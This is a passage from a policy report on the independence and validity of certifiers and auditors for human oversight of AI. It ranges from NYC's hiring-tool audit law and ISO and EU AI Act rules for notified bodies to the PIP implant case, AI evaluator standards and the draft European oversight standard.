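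A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, charged similar fees for its privacy seal but required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and comply with about three dozen rules. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample were untrustworthy. This looks much better than TRUSTe's record, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance, and the advantage did not hold among the more complex sites.

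BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and still had a backlog when it closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because few sites had chosen to take part. This fits the last step of a race to the bottom, in which the strict certifier leaves the market, though the cost of checking each applicant may have mattered as much as competition from a seal that was easier to get.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

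The nearest precedent in AI is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software like the recruiter's ranking tool. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools each year for bias by sex and race. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The employer also chooses and pays the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the employer or the result. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

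These audits mainly report the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. US employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Auditors therefore have no pass mark to lower, and employers have found other ways to avoid an unfavourable result.

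The simplest option for an employer is to decide that the law does not apply. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies using the same software can therefore reach different answers about whether it is covered. In the study *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

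These results don't show how many employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, others may have decided the law didn't cover their tools, and a few may have made the report too hard for a student to find in half an hour. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that missing evidence can't count as proof of a breach.

Several employers told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, although that alone doesn't exempt a tool from the law. The recruiter's employer might be tempted to use her oversight certificate the same way, as evidence that a person makes the decisions and that the ranking tool needs no bias audit. But the certificate would not show how much weight she gives the ranking.

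An employer can also pay for an audit and keep it private. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had done this. Publishing a poor result can invite a discrimination claim, which may cost more than the fine for not publishing. The published results were favourable. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that the researchers collected were below 0.8, while people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, if not most, would fall below that level. *Null Compliance* notes that the data can't prove selective publication, but it is the most plausible explanation. Selective publication has the same effect as publishing only the best of several credit ratings.

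Auditors still have plenty of discretion over the figures. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely let them decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules don't specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole decision, including the person who uses it. An auditor could therefore report on the ranking tool without checking whether the recruiter ever looks below the top twenty candidates.

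Gerchick and colleagues examined the 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, from 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the US by revenue, although an industry report says more than 98% of these companies use software to process applications. Some employers replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, which removed the earlier results. Many audits lacked demographic data or did not explain how the auditor had combined figures from different sources.

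Missing data can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9. If another 20 women did not state their sex and the tool rejected all of them, the true rate for women is 45 of 120 and the ratio falls to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues show that missing data could often hide ratios below 0.8. Even a complete audit may miss discrimination. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports on a Stanford study of hiring tools that can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

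The city did little to correct any of this in the law's first two years. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. According to the comptroller's summary, reprinted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

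According to the comptroller's figures, cited in *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT services firm, the department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies. The department received only two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city about such complaints, only three reached the right place. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of how many applicants had reason to complain.

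The department promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a larger budget and a research and analytics division. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy for AI stressed enforcing existing laws. In a November 2026 alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City*, the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Other places are also creating work for auditors. Belsky's *California creates independent AI auditors, but questions remain* (2026) describes two California bills on independent oversight of AI in workplaces.

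Local Law 144 is weaker evidence of a race to the bottom than the emissions tests. None of these studies shows that auditors won clients by being lenient, and employers had little need for lenient auditors when they could declare themselves exempt or withhold the report. If a rule removed both options, employers' main way to get a better result would be their choice of auditor, so pressure on auditors could increase just as the law began to work.

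### When strictness pays

Competition raised pass rates for some cars in New York State, but Bennett and colleagues found no clear effect for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely than other drivers to switch stations when there were alternatives nearby. Stations were apparently lenient towards the drivers they were most likely to lose. A certifier whose customers are on long contracts might likewise face less pressure to pass everyone, although long contracts would also protect a certifier that was lenient from the start.

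In the same model, stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and had no neighbours had a pass rate about 4.3 percentage points lower than comparable stations open to the public. Fleet vehicles may have been in worse condition in ways the data did not capture. But an organisation that repairs its own vans also has a reason to find faults before they become expensive, and it has no outside customer to please. An employer that wanted to find out which of its recruiters needed help might test them honestly for the same reason, but it would have less reason to do so if it only wanted a record to show a court.

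Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they could reward strict certifiers. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurance, auditing, purchasing requirements and investors' checks can all encourage safer AI. Their main precedent is cyber insurance, where insurers charge less for good security and may refuse customers whose security is poor. They also describe commercial property owners who replaced their roofs and made other improvements after premiums rose.

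In these examples, customers reduce their own risks to get cheaper cover, but none of the examples shows insurers distinguishing strict certifiers from lenient ones, or certifiers becoming stricter in response. Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that AI risks are hard to assess because AI systems are opaque and legal liability is uncertain, and they don't claim that markets alone can protect the public.

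Large buyers can have a similar influence. The security teams that turned away DeepDelver's company looked beyond the SOC 2 report because their own data would have been at risk. A customer of the recruiter's employer doesn't have the same reason to look further, because it loses nothing when she overlooks a good applicant.

An insurer that covers the employer against discrimination claims does have money at stake. Before setting a premium, it could ask for the number of seeded errors, the pass mark and the retake rule. But it would need enough claims to compare employers with strict and lenient certificates before it knew whether a strict one justified a discount, and few rejected applicants learn that they have grounds for a claim.

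## Independence rules for certifiers and notified bodies

Even if neither customers nor insurers reward strict certifiers, rules can limit a certifier's ties to the people it assesses. Several sets of independence rules already exist, and some address the same conflicts that arise in the market for oversight certificates, but each applies only to certain kinds of certifier.

| Rules | Whom they bind | Main limits | Who checks |
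|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Accredited certifiers of people | Training and certification in one firm only with safeguards | Accreditation body |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Accredited certifiers of products, processes and services | No consultancy for clients on what they certify | Accreditation body |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1, with 42006 for AI | Accredited certifiers of management systems | No management-system consultancy | Accreditation body |
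| AI Act, Article 31 | Notified bodies | No consultancy; independence from the provider and its competitors | National notifying authority |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Auditors of the largest online platforms | No related services for a year before or after; no fee that depends on the result | European Commission, through its supervision of the platforms |
| AEF-1 | Evaluators of AI models that adopt it | No control by the company under assessment; disclosure of other interests | The evaluator, with a checklist |

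### Certifying people

The rules closest to the recruiter's case are in ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the third edition in March 2026 (ISO, 2026). ISO writes standards but does not check compliance. A certifier that wants accreditation must meet the standard, and the accreditation body inspects the certifier.

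The standard deals directly with firms that sell both a course and an exam. In a draft of the new edition, ISO (2025) stated that offering training and certification within the same legal entity, or through a related body, "constitutes a threat to impartiality". The published edition keeps that sentence and, like the draft, allows the combination under five safeguards. The certifier must:

- document the threats to its impartiality and how it eliminates or minimises them;
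- demonstrate that its certification work is independent of the training;
- avoid giving the impression that buying both services brings an advantage;
- accept equivalent training from elsewhere, if it exists, wherever it requires training;
- keep trainers from examining or supervising candidates they have taught, unless it can show how it controls the conflict.

An accredited firm could therefore teach the recruiter for two days and examine her on the third. It could not advertise its course as the easier way to pass, and it would have to let candidates take the exam if they had completed an equivalent course with a competitor.

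The separation of trainers and examiners used to be stricter. Under the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024, trainers had to wait two years before examining someone they had taught, unless the certifier showed that a shorter wait did not compromise impartiality. The new edition sets no period. *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons* (Anastasopoulos, 2026), a presentation by a manager at the US accreditation body PJLA, describes the separation as "evidence-based, not rule-based". This helps a small certifier with only two qualified examiners. But an accreditation assessor can easily check a two-year gap, while judging whether a firm "controls" a conflict takes more work and leaves more room for argument.

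ISO also removed a sentence from the draft's impartiality clause that would have required certifiers to include "balanced participation of interested parties" in how they safeguard impartiality. The standard defines interested parties broadly enough to cover people affected by a certified person's work, so a certifier of recruiters might have had to involve job applicants. The published clause contains only the general duties to act impartially and manage conflicts.

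Those duties do not change who chooses and pays the certifier. A certifier may not let "commercial, financial or other pressures" compromise its impartiality, and it must monitor its relationships for threats. The standard gives commissions for referring new applicants as an example, so the certifier would have to consider arrangements like the referral platforms in the SOC 2 market, though a note says such relationships do not necessarily threaten impartiality.

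Some duties would make leniency easier to detect. ISO's final draft, *Conformity assessment* (2025), requires certifiers to monitor the reliability and fairness of their examiners' judgements and correct any deficiencies. An examiner who always gave weak candidates the benefit of the doubt might show up in the monitoring records. The accreditation body could see those records, but an employer comparing two certifiers could not. The draft requires a certifier to publish information such as its entry requirements and a description of its assessments, but not its pass rate.

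Certifiers have until 27 March 2029 to adapt, when the three-year international transition ends, according to IAS (2026), another US accreditation body. Since September, IAS has accepted new applications only under the 2026 edition, but certifiers it had already accredited can switch later. It will suspend the accreditation of any that miss the deadline and cancel it if they cannot get the suspension lifted within six months. Until the transition ends, a buyer who sees "accredited under ISO/IEC 17024" on a certificate has to ask which edition applies.

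Certifiers are themselves customers of the accreditation bodies that inspect them. EU law allows each member state only one national accreditation body, which may not make a profit or compete with certifiers, and a certifier normally has to use the one in its own country. In the United States, ANAB, IAS and PJLA all accredit organizations that certify people, so a certifier can choose which one to pay. This gives American accreditation bodies some of the same incentive to be lenient as the certifiers they inspect. Accreditation bodies check one another under international agreements, which should limit the problem. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, already lists the new ISO/IEC 17024 among the standards its members use.

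### Certifying processes and organisations

ISO/IEC 17024 covers the certification of people, so it does not fit a review of a company's oversight process, such as Quintant's. For accreditation to certify the process, the relevant standard would be ISO/IEC 17065, which covers products, processes and services. It bars a certifier from designing what it certifies and from offering consultancy on it to the same client. It also requires at least one person who took no part in the evaluation to review the results before the certifier decides. A firm that followed Advisori's five phases, from designing a client's oversight to validating it, could not then issue an accredited certificate for that oversight.

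A reviewer could instead seek accreditation as an inspection body under ISO/IEC 17020. According to European Accreditation, the 2026 edition replaces three categories of independence with two, "Type A" and "Type non-A". Type A inspection bodies are independent of the parties involved. A non-A body can therefore be accredited while belonging to the organisation whose work it inspects, and a customer who sees only the word "accredited" would not know which type it is.

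The basic standard for certifying management systems is ISO/IEC 17021-1. Its 2015 edition states that certifiers are paid by the clients they certify and that this is a potential threat to impartiality. The standard allows this payment but restricts what else a certifier can sell. The certifier, the rest of its legal entity and any entity it controls may not provide management-system consultancy, even to companies they do not certify. Someone who has advised a client on its management system must wait two years before auditing that client.

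This ban is stricter than the rule for certifiers of people, but training does not count as consultancy if it stays generic and the trainer does not offer solutions for a particular company. A certifier can therefore teach the recruiter's employer what the standard for AI management systems requires and later audit the employer against that standard, but the certifier can't write the employer's procedures.

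ISO/IEC 42006:2025, published in July 2025, adapts these rules to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. It adds requirements on auditors' knowledge of AI and on how long an audit should take. Both address problems that can arise in a cheap audit, because an auditor who does not understand AI, or who has only a day, will tend to accept whatever documents the client provides. The standard may improve the audit of the employer's procedures for choosing and training overseers, but the audit still does not test the recruiter.

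### Notified bodies under the AI Act

The ISO standards bind only certifiers that seek accreditation. The AI Act's rules for notified bodies are legally binding and have applied since 2 August 2025, well before the postponed duties on human oversight take effect.

Article 31 of the EU AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. The body, its top managers and its assessors must not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They must not do anything that conflicts with their independence of judgement, and this applies in particular to consultancy. A notified body also needs liability insurance and enough permanently available staff who understand the relevant AI systems, their data and the legal requirements.

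Under Article 33, a notified body may use a subcontractor or subsidiary only if the provider agrees and the other firm meets the same requirements. The notified body remains fully responsible for the result. Under Article 34, it must avoid unnecessary burdens on providers, especially small ones, without lowering the rigour of the assessment. It must also give its documents to the national notifying authority on request. That authority designates and monitors notified bodies, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw a designation. The European Commission can investigate a body whose competence is in doubt.

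The Act also makes it harder to shop around for a favourable result. A provider must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell one another which approvals they refuse, suspend or withdraw. Neither rule applies when an employer seeks an oversight certificate.

But a notified body sees very little of the oversight itself. Suppose a company builds a face-matching system for airports and must use a notified body. The company must assess in its technical documentation which oversight measures the system needs, including features that help users interpret its output. The notified body examines this documentation and the company's quality management system. If the company's evidence is not good enough, the notified body can ask for more tests or run them itself. It can confirm that the screen shows how uncertain a match is, that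 the system waits for a second person to verify the match, and that the stop button works.

The airport then buys the system and assigns two employees to verify matches at the end of a ten-hour shift. Article 26 makes the airport responsible for their competence. No notified body visits to check it, and the later audits under the Act concern the provider. A certificate for a system in an Annex III area can last up to four years, and during that time the airport could replace everyone who verifies matches without affecting the certificate.

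The recruiter is even further from this regime, because the provider of her ranking tool does its own assessment. Her employer may still come across a training company that calls itself a notified body, and the claim may be true. DEKRA, for instance, is a notified body for medical devices. But designation covers particular tasks under a particular law, and it does not make the company's AI oversight course official. The employer can check the list that the Commission must publish of bodies designated under the AI Act, which includes the activities each one covers.

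### The PIP breast implants

A notified body can miss serious fraud even when all the formal rules are in place. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. It filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone described in its paperwork. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body hired by PIP, assessed the company's quality system. In March 2010 the French health authority discovered the fraud and stopped the sales. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud in 2013.

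Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment, *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between November 1998 and November 2008, all announced in advance. In that time it never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an examination of the implants. The purchase records could have shown that PIP was buying too little medical-grade silicone for the number of implants it sold.

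The Court held that the law at the time did not impose a general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The manufacturer controlled most of that evidence, so a body that did not look for signs of fraud was unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to investigate.

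The Court accepted that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national law to decide when a patient can claim compensation from one. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017. In another case in 2020, it accepted that patients can in principle sue a notified body for breaching its duties. The Paris Court of Appeal went further in 2021 and found TÜV Rheinland negligent towards a group of claimants. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it too.

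This does not prove that TÜV Rheinland was lenient because PIP paid it, since a skilled fraud can also deceive an inspector with no financial interest. But a more thorough inspection would have taken time and perhaps lost TÜV Rheinland a client, and the law did not require one. A firm that certifies human oversight from documents is in a similar position. If the employer provides a training register and a log full of approvals, the certifier has no legal duty to visit and watch the recruiter work on a normal day.

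A rejected applicant would probably find it harder than Schmitt did to sue the certifier. The Court could infer that notified bodies exist to protect patients because EU law gave them a role in approving devices. The AI Act gives private oversight certificates no such role, so the applicant would need another basis for arguing that the certifier owed her a duty.

The EU tightened the rules for notified bodies after the scandal. The Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, requires surveillance audits at least once a year and an unannounced audit, in which the notified body tests a sample of devices, at least once every five years. Over the ten years in which TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits, these rules would have required at least ten audits, two of them unannounced. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Notified bodies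 must publish their standard fees, and manufacturers must disclose earlier applications that they withdrew or that another body refused. Experts from the Commission and other member states also help assess a body before it is designated.

The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body, but the reform made it harder for the manufacturer to hide a bad product and for the auditor to avoid inspecting it. The AI Act did not copy all of these changes. It requires periodic audits of the provider's quality system, during which the notified body may test the AI system again, but it sets no minimum number of unannounced visits and no limit on how long one auditor can work with the same provider.

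### Auditors of large online platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has more precise rules on what other business an auditor may do. Under Article 37, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers duties such as assessing and reducing the risks their services create.

The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit not to sell any in the 12 months after. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to data and premises and publish the audit report. If the result is not positive, the platform must explain how it will respond to the recommendations.

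These limits would affect several sellers of oversight tools. A consultancy that designed the recruiter's override screen in January could not assess it in June. A reviewer that gave a score of 54 out of 100 could not sell repairs for a year afterwards. This ban on related work is easier to enforce than a general duty to be impartial, because invoices show what an auditor sold and when.

The platform still selects the auditor and can replace it the following year. Publishing the audit reports partly offsets this, because regulators, researchers and journalists can compare reports on different platforms and notice an unusually generous one. Oversight reviews are usually private, so outsiders can rarely make this comparison.

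### AEF-1 and the evaluators of AI models

Organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour face the same independence problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside vendors they choose. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the EU's AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that external evaluators of the most powerful general-purpose models should have.

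Some evaluators have written their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for third-party evaluations, on 4 December 2025 (Transluce, *Governance*). Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, founded and chairs the Forum. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarises the minimum conditions in AEF-1. The evaluator needs enough access to the model, computing power and time, as well as control over the scope, the methods and how it presents the results. The company under assessment must not control the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest.

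*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026, adds conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. It says that leading AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators, and that the evaluators should not do other significant business with those companies or accept payment that depends on their findings. Applied to oversight certificates, the condition on other business would exclude any consultancy that also advises the employer.

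In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, a blog post of 28 November, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's members are not independent enough for this role. Wealthy investors hold stakes in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman considers whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust an assessment materially less, a test taken from METR, an evaluator of AI models, and asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with oil companies. The post does not show that any evaluator changed a finding, but Bak-Coleman is mainly concerned with whether the public can be expected to trust the evaluators.

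People involved in the Forum replied by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. This led to a second post on 3 December, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which examines the text for loopholes. One is that the AEF-1 checklist question about employment covers only people on the evaluation who simultaneously work for the company or its direct competitors. It misses people who have just left the company or hope to join it, while the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about interests from the previous four years. When METR assessed the AI developer Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the correct answer to the checklist question was still "No", and that was the answer given. Bak-Coleman learned of the job discussions from the disclosure section of METR's own assessment, so METR was more open than the checklist required. An evaluator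 with something to hide could have given the same answer and disclosed nothing else.

Another loophole is that AEF-1 bars control by the company under assessment but does not expressly bar control by a competitor, although the evaluator would have to disclose a competitor's shareholding. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, invested in Goodfire in 2025. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and Anthropic may no longer hold the stake. Article 31 of the AI Act already requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider's competitors, so the Forum could have borrowed that rule. Two American heart associations have a milder rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on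 the relevant recommendations.

Adan and colleagues raise the separate problem of who controls the resources an evaluator needs. They examined twelve projects that evaluated AI in African languages or settings. In these projects, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding or access to models never achieved more than partial independence. An evaluator that depends on a company for future access may avoid findings that would put that access at risk, even if it meets every condition on ownership and fees.

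This could also affect the best kind of oversight exam, in which the certifier plants errors in the output of the recruiter's own ranking tool. The certifier needs access to the tool, and the provider may refuse it if the certifier's last exam revealed an embarrassing fault. The certifier would then depend on a company that doesn't pay it and isn't named in its contract with the employer.

Donations can reduce an evaluator's dependence on customers, though how much is debatable. Adan and colleagues treat a charitable grant as a resource the evaluator controls, because the company under assessment can't withdraw it. Bak-Coleman asks where the donor's money comes from and whether the donor also profits from AI. A donor with a large stake in an AI company might prefer good news about it, though the donor's influence would be less direct than that of a client deciding whether to renew a contract.

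### Sellers outside these regimes

The firm that sells the recruiter's half-day course and certificate does not have to follow any of these rules. It has not applied for accreditation, so the ISO standards do not bind it. It is not a notified body, because it assesses neither AI systems nor their providers. It does not audit online platforms, and AEF-1 covers evaluations of AI models, not of people. General law on misleading advertising still applies, so the firm must not falsely claim to be accredited. But it can teach the recruiter and examine her on the same slides the same day, offer unlimited retakes and keep its pass rate secret.

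A competitor that seeks accreditation takes on costs that this firm avoids. It needs documented controls, conflict declarations from its examiners and regular assessments by the accreditation body, and it may have to turn down profitable consultancy. If employers treat the two firms' certificates alike, the competitor cannot recover these costs by charging more. Accreditation can help only where buyers ask for it, and the AI Act gives employers no reason to do so.

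Employers who ask whether a certifier is accredited still have to check which credentials the accreditation covers, since a certifier such as IAPP can be accredited for some and not others. Even an accredited credential for "AI compliance professionals" could cover writing policies and include no exercise in catching wrong outputs.

Accreditation also checks mainly how a certifier works. An assessor can inspect the exam records, watch an examiner mark answers and confirm that the recruiter's trainer did not grade her. ISO/IEC 17024 does require exams to be valid, but an assessor can confirm that experts approved the questions and that the certifier followed its procedures without learning whether people who pass catch more errors at work.

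## How standard-setters could validate the tools

A standard could require evidence that people who pass an exam catch more errors at work. European standard-setters are writing a standard on human oversight, but it mainly concerns the design of AI systems. A test of overseers will probably have to come from a separate standard or certification scheme.

### The European draft on human oversight

The draft is prEN 18229-3, part of a planned series called the AI trustworthiness framework. It comes from Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021 to write AI standards. The draft was published on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), its page on the website of DIN, the German standards body. It covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight in every sector.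 DIN says the main readers are organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. In the recruiter's case, that means the provider of the ranking tool, not her employer.

DIN charges at least €105.20 for the text but publishes the table of contents free. The main chapter sorts oversight measures into three groups: reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. Other headings cover overload, how quickly a person has to react, training material for overseers, and functions for disregarding, overriding or reversing an output.

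Only one heading, "Testing for automation bias", directly concerns evidence that oversight works. That clause and the one on awareness of automation bias together take up less than a page. No heading mentions detection rates, seeded errors or a pass mark. The provider could run even a demanding test of automation bias on volunteers before selling the software, and the results would not show how the recruiter performs. The only heading on people's competence concerns manual reviewers in remote biometric identification, where Article 14 itself requires competent verifiers.

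The Commission's order to the standard-setters explains much of this. The Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that the order covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43. It does not cover Article 26, which requires deployers to assign competent overseers. The Commission also reviews standards against a checklist that favours reproducible tests and requirements on a product's design and properties over requirements on an organisation's competence or resources. A clause requiring recruiters to catch 80% of seeded errors would fit that checklist badly, even if everyone on the committee wanted it.

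Buyers should check the part number when a seller claims to follow the draft. Until early 2026, Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. The committee then split the text. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a status list from July, shows Part 1 covering only logging, Part 2 transparency and Part 3 human oversight. The AESIA guideline of December 2025 and a page by the German engineering association VDE still name Part 1 as the oversight standard. A seller of logging software could therefore follow Part 1 exactly without knowing anything about the oversight requirements.

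### What remains before citation

The draft creates no presumption of conformity until CEN and CENELEC have published it as a standard and the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. National standards bodies normally vote on a draft twice, at the enquiry and at the end. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional rule that lets a draft skip the second vote if it passes the enquiry. The committee then addresses the enquiry comments in the next version. The first edition could therefore omit a requirement for measured detection rates even if a national body had persuaded everyone that the standard should include it.

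The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, after a standard is published, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law. The first AI Act standard to complete the route was EN 18286, on providers' quality management. It failed its enquiry in January 2026, drew 1,288 comments, and was adopted in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, it became applicable on 14 October, after a Commission decision in the Official Journal. That was eight and a half months after the enquiry closed. At the same pace, the oversight standard would be cited in the Official Journal in June 2027, about five months before the high-risk duties start for recruitment tools. This forecast is weak because it rests on one precedent, and experts may find it harder to agree on oversight than on quality management.

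The Commission also considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard that certifiers already sell audits against, could serve instead of EN 18286. It concluded that the standard's concept of risk differs too much from the Act's. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore does not give a provider a presumption of conformity.

ISO/IEC 42105, a draft international document, adds guidance on how people should control and monitor AI systems. Comments on the draft closed on 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025), and it was still in development in July. It may help an employer organise the recruiter's work, but a certifier could not pass or fail her against it because it contains only recommendations.

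JTC 21's standard EN 18274:2026 already sets out the knowledge, skills and attitudes that AI ethicists need. A similar standard for overseers would give certifiers a common starting point, but work on it could be delayed. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC postponed new projects not directly linked to the Commission's request, and tied the pause to the public enquiries on the requested standards.

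### Who sits on the committee

The members of JTC 21 help decide what counts as adequate oversight, and outsiders can't easily find out who employs them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The group argues that a few large companies dominate the work, and it wants the Commission to publish the minutes and the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients. The Ombudsman began an inquiry in September 2025.

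The Commission replied that it holds no record of affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about one another. Other sources provide only some of the missing information. StandICT.eu's page on the oversight draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, names three experts involved, two of them as convenors, and gives their countries but not their employers.

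The Commission answers the charge that industry dominates the committee by citing a committee survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But only 146 of the 195 eligible participants responded. If 74 of them, the smallest possible majority, came from those groups and all 49 non-respondents worked for industry, the groups' true share would be 38%. The "independents" may also include consultants with industry clients.

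A head count is also a poor measure of influence. In a presentation for CEN-CENELEC (2026), ETUC described its role as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". It has a right to give an opinion, but the national standards bodies do the voting. It also doesn't have an expert for each of the 34 members. The Commission gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, including AI.

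The Commission argues that technical standards need industry expertise and that companies are their main users. This is fair for a standard on logging, but much of the expertise needed to test overseers lies outside industry. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* calls for more input from psychology and research on how people use computers. Rejected applicants also have an interest that neither employers nor software firms share. The rules for certifying people are stricter about representation. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — General requirements for bodies operating certification of persons* (2025), the draft of the current ISO/IEC 17024, requires certification schemes to represent the parties significantly concerned "without any interest predominating".

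In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, told the Commission that important questions about transparency remained. In her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked what legal means the Commission has to demand more openness. The Commission maintains that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, because a standard has legal effect only after it is cited. Even if that is correct, the experts have already decided what to measure by the time a standard is cited.

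### Eight steps to a validated exam

Under ISO/IEC 17024, the scheme owner is the organisation that develops and maintains the rules for a certificate. It can be the certifier, a public authority or another body. A scheme owner could validate an exam for overseers in eight steps, most of which have a counterpart in the 2025 draft.

| Step | Nearest rule in the ISO/IEC 17024 draft |
|---|---|
| 1. Analyse the overseer's job | Identify the tasks and the competence each one needs |
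| 2. Build cases with seeded errors | Match the assessment to that competence, with help from subject experts |
| 3. Pilot the cases | Verify that the assessment is fair, valid and reliable |
| 4. Check reliability | Show that exams are comparable in content and difficulty |
| 5. Compare scores with error detection at work | Reaffirm validity at justified intervals, for example with statistics; no comparison with work required |
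| 6. Set and justify the pass mark | Ensure the validity of pass and fail decisions |
| 7. Publish the results | Publish a description of the assessments; no statistics required |
| 8. Retest when the AI system changes | Take changes in technology into account when setting the recertification interval |

In the draft, the certification scheme defines what a valid assessment has to measure. If the scheme owner defines the job as knowing the AI Act, an exam can be valid without showing any candidate a wrong ranking. The job analysis is therefore the most important step.

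For the recruiter, an analyst would watch several people use the ranking tool, record their decisions and ask where a missed error would do the most harm. The tasks might include comparing the top twenty with the job requirements, sampling applicants further down, correcting a misread CV and reporting faults to the provider. An exam limited to the top twenty would leave out the sampling, which protects lower-ranked applicants such as the candidate in 140th place. The certificate should also name the job, because an employer learns far more from "reviews ranked job applications" than from "oversees AI".

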